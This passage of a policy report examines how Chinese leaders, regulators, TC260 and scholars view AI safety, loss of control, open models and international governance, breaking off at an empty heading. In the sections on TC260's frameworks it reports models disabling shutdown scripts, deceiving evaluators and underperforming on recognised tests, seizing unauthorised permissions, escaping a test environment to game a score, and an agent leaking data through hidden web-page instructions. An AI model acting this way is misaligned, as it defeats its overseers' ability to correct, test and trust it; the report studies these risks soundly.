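# Chinese Elite and Research Attitudes to AI Safety, International Governance and Arms Control, and the Role of Strategic Culture

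## Who speaks for China on AI, and how can their views be known?

China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its government regulates AI models at home, campaigns for international rules and is bringing AI into the armed forces. Other countries are therefore affected by how dangerous Chinese decision-makers think AI is and what limits they would accept on it. In this report, the "elite" means party and state leaders, regulators, military writers, senior scholars and the heads of AI companies. They publish a great deal and rarely contradict each other in public, so the weight of any one statement depends on who made it, who it was for, and how much power they have to act on it.

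### The bodies that decide

Power over AI policy lies with the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the state through commissions of senior leaders and through party committees inside state bodies. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes roughly this division of labour on the civilian side:

| Body | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Party leadership: Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the party commissions | Sets the political line and approves major decisions |
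| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues the big development plans, such as the AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes technical standards and risk frameworks under the CAC's guidance |
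| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among ministries |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses and co-signs the CAC's rules; its think tank CAICT tests models and writes reports |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large projects |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy, with its Department of Arms Control as coordinator |
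| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls |

The CAC matters most for understanding what Chinese companies must do. It is the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC and the bodies under it have widened their work to psychological harms, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had thought the agency's lead might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content, its core competence. The NDRC's role is less clear. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy but never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. He describes parts of his account as informed speculation.

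The armed forces are outside this structure. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, and civilian regulators do not write its rules. When Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in 2024, Beijing listed six participating bodies, none of them military. According to Sheehan, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, and powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so. As a result, the people foreigners hear from most are not representative of those who make the decisions.

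Outside government, scholars have more influence than company heads. Academics fill the official advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, as Sheehan explained in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Chinese executives are less interested than American ones in shaping public debate, and less able to do so. Some of the same scholars belong to CnAISDA, the network that China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

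### Four terms, and a word with two meanings

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Definitions of loss of control vary, and Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies such risks, grades it from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". Chinese officials use both ideas. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists weak safety alignment in training as a risk and cites reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task.

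Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons, or on conduct that could start a war. Verification is how the parties check that the others comply. AI researchers use the word differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean assessing whether a system works as specified. An agreement on AI might need both kinds of verification, because a state would have to show that it had run the agreed tests, and the tests would have to be sound.

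The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes more trouble than any of these because it means both safety, the absence of accidents, and security, the absence of threats. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for about five years, adopted the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The party's English version is a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more literal rendering is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Both use "safety", but the Chinese also permits "security", which would change the instruction. Regulators concerned with safety would check whether a model could cause a disaster or escape its operators, while those concerned with security would guard the state against hackers, hostile suppliers and subversive content.

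Sheehan resolved the ambiguity, as far as anyone can, from the clause's placement. It comes right after cybersecurity in a subsection on public safety that also covers food, drugs and biosafety, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

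In other texts, "security" is plainly the better reading of *anquan*. Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law, which Decoding China quotes, puts the state's power to govern first among the things to protect. The CAC's March 2025 standards for generative AI list 31 risks under the heading of *anquan*, starting with violations of "core socialist values", according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

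Translators have not treated the word consistently either. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) used "security". The Chinese drafters of a later standard also chose "security" for their English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation. TC260 itself now uses "safety". English readers could mistake this for a change in Beijing's thinking, but the Chinese word has stayed the same.

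### Weighing the evidence by its cost

Chinese sources differ in what they cost the people who produce them, which gives a rough order of trust:

1. Binding rules and budgets. Companies must obey a rule, officials must enforce it, and rival agencies often have to agree on it first. Ten of them jointly issued the measures on ethics review of AI research of 3 April 2026, as Geopolitechs reported in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Money spent on safety work counts for as much, since it could have gone into building models.
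2. Votes and signatures. A government that breaks its word pays in reputation, but the price depends on the text. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, which placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had a separate reason to sign: they feared exclusion from international rule-making.
3. Leaders' speeches. These are cheap to give, but officials below have to act on them.
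4. Standards documents. Framework 3.0 is voluntary. Regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they judge a company, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview that 华侨网 carried under the title *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).
5. Scholars' articles. Legal scholars have written whole draft AI laws, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that these have no legal effect.
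6. Interviews and statements to foreign audiences. They commit the speaker to almost nothing.

The order needs to be used with care because statements from different levels are often the same statement. Framework 3.0, from September 2026, contains a sentence on monitoring, early warning and keeping AI under human control that matches one in Xi's speech of two months earlier nearly character for character. This shows that the speech reached the standards committee, but not that the committee had come to the same view independently. Phrases also travel upwards, so a lower-level document can be an early sign of a higher-level one. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi adopted the principle in October 2023.

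A more serious difficulty is that the evidence reflecting the most commitment mostly concerns the wrong risk. China's binding rules on AI grew out of content control, so they show much about political censorship but little about what officials think of systems that escape human direction. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI "safety and security" that some Western analysts read as agreement on catastrophic risk. The China Media Project is sceptical, because ten of the 17 also had input into the CAC's 2025 standards, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put political risks at the top. It infers that the pledge means the same thing as the standards. That goes too far, since a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of it. But the comparison shows that the pledge alone proves very little, and that a model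 can pass China's mandatory tests without anyone having examined its most dangerous abilities.

Interviews are at the bottom of the ranking, but they can be franker than the sources above them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi spoke in July. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and information control, and he found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo, at the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and thought the meaning of *anquan* was starting to widen. Both may be right if the leadership now uses the term more broadly than the regulators do in their daily work.

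Company heads also told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the companies may not know of the plan, that officials may disagree, or that the planned restriction may be narrow. The executives may also have known and seen no reason to tell a visitor.

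### What the public record leaves out

Chinese scholars can and do discuss AI risk despite censorship. They can warn that AI may escape human control, because Xi has said as much, but they would have great trouble publishing an argument that the party's own use of AI is the danger, or that the PLA should halt a weapons programme. People who expect trouble also censor themselves. Public agreement with the official line is therefore weak evidence of belief, and departures from the stock phrases deserve more attention than repetitions of them. Gaps in the record are also ambiguous. The national standards body, for example, has become less open and often delays publication, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

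Foreign readers see only what someone chose to translate. Jeffrey Ding, who runs the newsletter ChinAI, lets subscribers vote on what to translate. For the issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, they picked a CAICT white paper over the article Ding preferred, which was about people who resist AI. An audience that cares about AI safety will therefore get more Chinese writing on safety than a fair sample would contain.

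Analysts can partly correct for this, for example by checking whether an institution follows through. Ding noticed that CAICT's safety benchmark covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024, but the update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Another check is to compare the Chinese and English versions of a statement. Xinhua, the state news agency, published Xi's July address in Chinese (*习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, 2026) and in English (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In the Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The English says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development. Xi later asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable.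 The English has "safe, secure and controllable", which translates *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and drops "reliable". The English version therefore emphasizes safety somewhat more than the Chinese. The differences are small, though, and both versions include the demand that AI always remain under human control.

### Control, openness and arms

China's calls for global AI governance in 2026 are hard to reconcile with its support for open-source AI. In July, Xi asked for a global governance framework "at an early date". On 23 October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss rules that apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yet Xi's July speech also urged countries to encourage open source. Just before the speech,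 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that no one can repair every copy once a model is released.

On 8 October, Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called at the United Nations for stronger multilateral arms control (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026). Party doctrine, meanwhile, directs the PLA to become an "intelligentised" force, with AI in its weapons and command systems.

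One possible explanation is that leaders' priorities shift with their confidence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 policy has swung between control and growth as China's view of its own technological and economic strength has changed. Others point to regime security, the wish for status, or strategic culture, the lasting assumptions about conflict and force that a country's elite is said to share. These explanations predict different behaviour. If relative strength drives policy, Beijing would tighten control of open models as Chinese companies catch up with American ones, and the export restrictions it was reportedly considering in July would be an early example.

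## What have China's leaders and regulators said and done about dangerous AI?

Chinese leaders have asked for "controllable" AI since 2017, but Xi Jinping's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI came only in July 2026. TC260 warned of this earlier and in more detail, in a risk framework it has revised every year since 2024. The rules companies must obey have changed much less. They mostly concern the content a model produces, and the standard for public chatbots has no category for a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown.

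### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

The State Council's 2017 AI plan was mainly a plan for growth, intended to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also included the goal of making AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable, controllable), and set 2025 as the target date for a first body of AI law and a capacity to assess AI risks. Xi used the same three adjectives in Shanghai in 2026.

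The adjectives fit several policies. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of the specialists who assessed Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official could ask for controllable AI and mean only that Chinese data centres should use Chinese chips.

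Officials became more specific after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023 the foreign ministry urged countries to develop technology for governing AI, including the use of AI to prevent AI risks. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations, includes the passage. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations. In July 2024 the Third Plenum made AI oversight a party instruction.

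Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, raised the dangers of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He compared AI to a car whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, and he warned against unrestrained competition between countries. A speech to foreign executives commits Beijing to little, but the comparison explains how Chinese leaders can promote AI and warn about it without feeling any contradiction, because it treats safety measures as what makes faster development possible. Xi made the same point in July 2026, when he compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

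In October 2025, the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law and added a clause on AI. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, took this as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. A national law is about as firm a commitment as the Chinese system produces, but this clause binds the state and sets no tests or thresholds for developers.

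Much of what Xi said about safety in July 2026 was also familiar. He had asked the Politburo for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025. His closing call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" was new. According to Arcesati, Xi had raised loss of control at a January 2026 Politburo study session on future technologies in general, but had never before applied the term to AI specifically. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noted that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list, whereas Xi gave the second of his four main points to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks. Xi had also dwelt on AI safety at a national science conference a few days earlier.

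It is less certain what Xi meant by loss of control (失控). A year earlier, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) had found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguished a system that stops following rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage a system, and either can happen without the other. Arcesati thinks Xi probably had misbehaving systems in mind. She doubts that the leadership worries about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do, and cites an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay had a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. On that reading, people who let machines think for them would also have lost control, even if the machines followed their instructions.

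Lu attributes the shift to China's position in the AI race. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general models that applications run on) as a distant concern and thought regulating the applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, leaders had more reason to engage with risks that foreign governments and scientists cared about, particularly if they wanted to lead on governance. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

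### Three editions of the TC260 framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and new editions in September 2025 and 2026. For the third edition, it brought in research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is therefore a fair guide to what technical experts close to the regulator think.

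Loss of control has become steadily more prominent in TC260's guidance. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed it last among the risks, under "ethical risks", as the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". The framework described systems that could acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans".

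The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In an appendix, the drafters asked for a control system that leaves humans with "final decision-making authority", and they also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" (quoted in China Daily, 2025). He thought the aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

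In the 2026 edition, TC260 kept escape from human control as a possible long-term consequence of AI, but it also listed "behaviour that deviates from expectations" alongside hallucination as a defect of models themselves. TC260 wrote that a model may break rules to finish a task, or take permissions and outside resources that nobody granted it. The drafters were now describing faults in existing models, whereas two years earlier they had speculated about future ones. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by 杭州网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng attributes the change to AI agents. Earlier models only answered questions, but since late 2025 agents have carried out tasks, and their actions online can now have physical effects.

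Official treatment of deception changed in a similar way. The 2024 list of risks did not include models misleading their testers. By 2026 TC260 was warning that models may actively deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities, and it cited reports of models that recognised a test and then deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done. It added that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety testing, which the regulator relies on before models are released.

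In 2024 the drafters mentioned AI that copies itself but not AI that improves itself. In the preface to the 2026 edition, they wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. They also called for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks.

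Misuse was prominent from the start. The first edition already warned that AI could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training. The second edition described "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for such weapons, meaning the spread of dangerous knowledge rather than AI disobeying people. It also discussed the dangers of open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the subject but find the remedy unsatisfying, since it amounts to a call for better assessment of inherited flaws. The third edition has much more on hacking, including attackers who direct complex operations in plain language and agents that start an attack on their own while doing a legitimate task. TC260 mentions a model that escaped its test environment and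 broke into real outside systems to improve its score.

Other priorities stayed the same between the 2024 and 2026 editions of the framework. Both put innovation first among their aims, and both list foreign export controls as an *anquan* risk because they could cut China off from chips and software. That entry reflects a trade dispute with the United States, so counting the framework's entries would overstate official concern about dangerous AI.

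Companies do not have to follow the framework, but it has led to standards. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the second edition introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely it is used. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer take the framework's record of leading to standards as evidence that it is meant mainly for Chinese ministries and developers, despite its official English translation. They also note that TC260 released the second edition at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting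 that would have given it a foreign audience.

When the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said there were still gaps that urgently needed filling in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Both spoke to CCTV News (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Guardrails are among the easier things to test, so if regulators do not yet check them routinely, a reliable official test for deception is probably some way off.

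### A medium-to-low priority

Officials can list a risk without treating it as urgent. In a comprehensive report on AI safety published in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might escape human control. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the think tank still ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank was probably CAICT, which was publishing safety tests of coding models at the time.

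CAICT's own governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), has a similar outlook. Its preface calls for a "safety core" built into the "flywheel" of AI development and sets out to find measures that industry can apply now. The report does list "value alignment lapses", but among the "unknown risks" that come with fast-growing capabilities, as ChinAI noted. One of its four authors comes from the Ministry of Public Security.

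Ranking risks by near-term likelihood is sensible when inspectors are limited, because fraud and faulty code do damage every day. It works less well for risks that take a long time to prepare for. If China needs five years to develop sound tests and emergency procedures, and AGI is perhaps ten years away, the work has to start well before the danger looks likely. Loss of control is also ranked as a risk of AGI, but the incidents TC260 described in September 2026 involved models that already existed.

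On 10 February 2026, CAICT added "frontier safety" to its AI safety benchmark, with tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. The year's first results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. The published testing mostly dealt with more immediate problems than loss of control, as one would expect if that was a medium-to-low priority.

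On 10 September, four days before the new framework appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

### What the law requires of developers

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have needed to assess its safety and file it with the authorities. The CAC's standard of March 2025, in effect since that November, sets out what a model must satisfy. After the political entries at the top, its 31 risks cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers must filter training data and put a bank of test questions to the model, which they update at least monthly. Set against the three kinds of danger in TC260's framework, the duties look like this:

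| Danger | What developers must do | What testing exists |
|---|---|---|
| Political and other banned content | File public services with the CAC and meet the 31-risk standard | Mandatory: at least 2,000 questions |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Obey general criminal and security law; TC260 advises keeping weapons data out of training | CAICT's benchmark includes it, but a pass is not a condition of release |
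| Deception, unauthorised action, loss of control | Mainly voluntary guidance from TC260 | CAICT's benchmark includes deception and loss of control; published results lag behind |

The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company builds and uses only internally. This makes sense for content control, because a chatbot cannot spread forbidden ideas to people who have no access to it. But it leaves a large gap in addressing the danger raised in TC260's preface, because a company that used AI to improve its next model would do so in its own laboratory, possibly months before it had anything to file. The ethics review measures of April 2026 do cover research, so they are the existing rules most likely to apply at that stage.

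Companies' concerns match the table. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people in Chinese industry as focused on American chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance, copyright in training data and rules for human-like AI companions. Many Chinese experts also believe China already has a fairly complete system of AI governance, and they ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework, should lead the discussion on safety.

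A general AI law would be the obvious way to turn TC260's warnings into legal duties. The State Council put a draft on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. Two groups of legal scholars have kept working on their own versions, and in early 2026 both gave more space to extreme risks. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined a fourth edition of their model law. It would require foundation model developers to monitor, assess and take technical steps against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures, and would extend these duties to cover AI agents. The other group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, called for technical safety standards for frontier AI and for accountability when extreme risks materialise. Concordia AI thought any national law had become more likely to include such provisions, but could not say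 whether or when one would be passed. Scholars were still producing drafts in October 2026.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more doubtful that these academic debates have much influence on policy. It reports that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly framework. The risks change every year, and a framework is quick to revise. Because it isn't binding, the CAC also doesn't have to punish a leading Chinese company for breaking it.

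Even so, there are signs of tightening. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, she described Beijing as willing to slow down model releases because it sees the contest with the United States as lasting a decade. By late October 2026, the export restrictions that the press had reported in July had become new controls on AI, although Concordia AI judged that they would not end the release of open-weight models. Export controls could reflect fear of misuse abroad or a wish to keep valuable technology at home. Arcesati raised this doubt in July, and the new controls do not resolve it.

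### Does "safety" mean the party's safety?

The China Media Project argues that Western observers misunderstand the whole system when they see it as a sign of growing concern with AI safety. It names Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among those who have found common ground. It bases its argument on what Chinese tests count as unsafe. One set of sample questions, which a key body in drafting the CAC's standard helped to write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism.

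The project then asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions place under "undermining national unity". The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. A few questions to three models are a small sample, but the answers are what one would expect under the standard.

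The project argues that censorship may itself be a danger, as well as a distraction from safety. Some researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information among the catastrophic risks. By that standard, a safety regime that trains every public chatbot to repeat the party's line would add to the danger. Anyone who gives political freedom much weight in judging AI has to count this against the Chinese system, even if its tests become good at detecting deceptive models.

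The objection is weaker as a claim about what Chinese regulators are able or willing to do, because the institutions that police content are also taking up technical risks. In March 2026 TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, after previously grouping it with quantum computing and other new technologies. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries. CAICT's benchmark also tests for both content safety and loss of control. Companies must already submit models through the filing system before launch, and adding a test to that system would be easier than building a new regulator.

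The spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in China early in 2026, tested these institutions. In February the industry ministry warned of security flaws through its vulnerability database. In March the emergency centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a playfully titled "safe lobster farming manual", which also warned, as one would expect from that ministry, that the agent could be used to spread misinformation. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the software. Several agencies acted quickly, and most of what they did was ordinary technical safety work.

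However, the machinery for testing content can only partly be reused to test for dangerous behavior. In a content test, testers ask a model a question and check its answer. To find out whether a model would seize permissions or evade shutdown, they have to give it tools and a long task, watch what it does, and allow for the possibility that it has detected the test. Experience with 2,000 political questions does little to prepare them for that. TC260's priorities for standards in 2026 included agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications by risk. They had no entry for deception or self-improvement, which TC260's own framework later described, in September of that year.

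## What do Chinese scientists and policy scholars think about alignment and loss of control?

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote about self-improving AI five years before TC260 did. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors described an AGI that improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability, a process known as an "intelligence explosion". They argued that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had already made similar arguments, but Sheehan thought the paper notable because of Gao's standing. Gao sat on several government advisory bodies, and in 2024 he was still the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

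On 2 December 2026, Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that nobody should restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

Gao may not have changed his mind. At the World AI Conference in 2024 he called AGI a distant possibility, and someone can believe that AGI would be catastrophic without countermeasures but is too far off to justify restrictions today. But the claim that AGI is far off is hard to maintain now that TC260 has described AI as already speeding up its own development. Much of the disagreement among Chinese experts is also about timing, or about who would gain from a slowdown, rather than about whether a system beyond human control would be dangerous.

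### The case for acting now

Andrew Yao is probably the most respected computer scientist in China. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. In 2004 he returned to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he created an undergraduate class whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. At the 2024 conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech as evidence that Yao says the same things in China as abroad. The audience included many foreigners, but the event was state-backed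 and Chinese officials were in the room.

Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction because nobody had found a way to protect people from it. He thought a solution for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might take decades. His argument puts the burden on developers to show that a superintelligence wouldn't turn against people, which nobody can yet do. Someone who shares Gao's outlook would reply that engineers have never had such proof in advance, and that they make a technology trustworthy by building and correcting it. That approach works if the early failures are small enough to recover from, which Zeng doubts.

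In 2024, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed that developers should advance along a "45-degree line" on a graph of capability against safety, so that both rise together. The idea has become the organising principle of Chinese AI safety work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026. The host found little dispute among people in the field that Chinese AI was below the line. Part of the idea's appeal is that a laboratory can get back to the line by doing more safety work, without slowing down. But nobody has a common scale for safety and capability, so a laboratory can always claim to be close to the line.

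Xue Lan of Tsinghua has the longest record among the policy scholars. He chaired the science ministry committee that introduced the principle of human control in 2021. He was also the lead drafter of a 2024 report that called for governments to treat safety research as a global public good by funding risk assessment tools and sharing them through an international network. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yao and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

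Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security research centre at Tsinghua, urged the major AI powers in a February 2025 op-ed to keep cooperation on catastrophic risks separate from their other disputes. She also disagreed with Bengio's view that publishing the weights of powerful models is dangerous. Fu conceded that people can misuse open models more easily, but thought that openness helps outsiders find faults. This is a good argument for ordinary software, where users can install a corrected version, but it is weaker for open models because, as TC260 points out, nobody can repair every copy after release.

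### Reasons for doubt

Other Chinese experts accept that AI carries serious risks but think the state can manage them. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this as the prevailing view among policymakers. They are confident partly because China regulates the services companies offer rather than the underlying models. The largest models are too big for most individuals to run, so officials can concentrate on the businesses that run them. If a model proved dangerous, officials could remove it from Chinese platforms and pressure cloud providers. The podcast host found this plausible inside China but thought the people hosting him overlooked the rest of the world, where no government has similar powers over the internet. A pathogen designed abroad with a Chinese model could still reach China.

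The case for putting present harms first comes mostly from officials. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He feared, for example, that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Lee concludes that the Chinese argue mainly about control and speed, rather than safety and speed as Americans do.

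Some researchers who work on AI safety also keep their distance from the wider American debate. The podcast host asked a widely published professor in the field whether colleagues compared estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and whether they had read *AI 2027*, an American scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. The professor said no to both, called the scenario "too political", and asked whether Americans really did that. One conversation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a field in which people treat deception or loss of control as engineering problems that they can work on without a view on human extinction.

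The suspicion that safety is a pretext for holding China back was voiced much more loudly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. Similar calls from American executives that summer had drawn little reaction in China, but Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Experts told the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

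This objection has some merit, since Amodei's plan did ask China to accept a lasting disadvantage. But it doesn't show the danger is imaginary, and some of the same coverage assumed the danger was real. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published two days earlier, an expert argued that no winner of an AI race could escape its risks and that cooperation was the only way forward.

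*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism rather than outright rejection outside the state media. Some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang of their growing concern about frontier risks and their interest in slowing down as one possible response. These remarks departed from a harsh official line, so they deserve more weight than most private statements to foreigners.

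### What they signed

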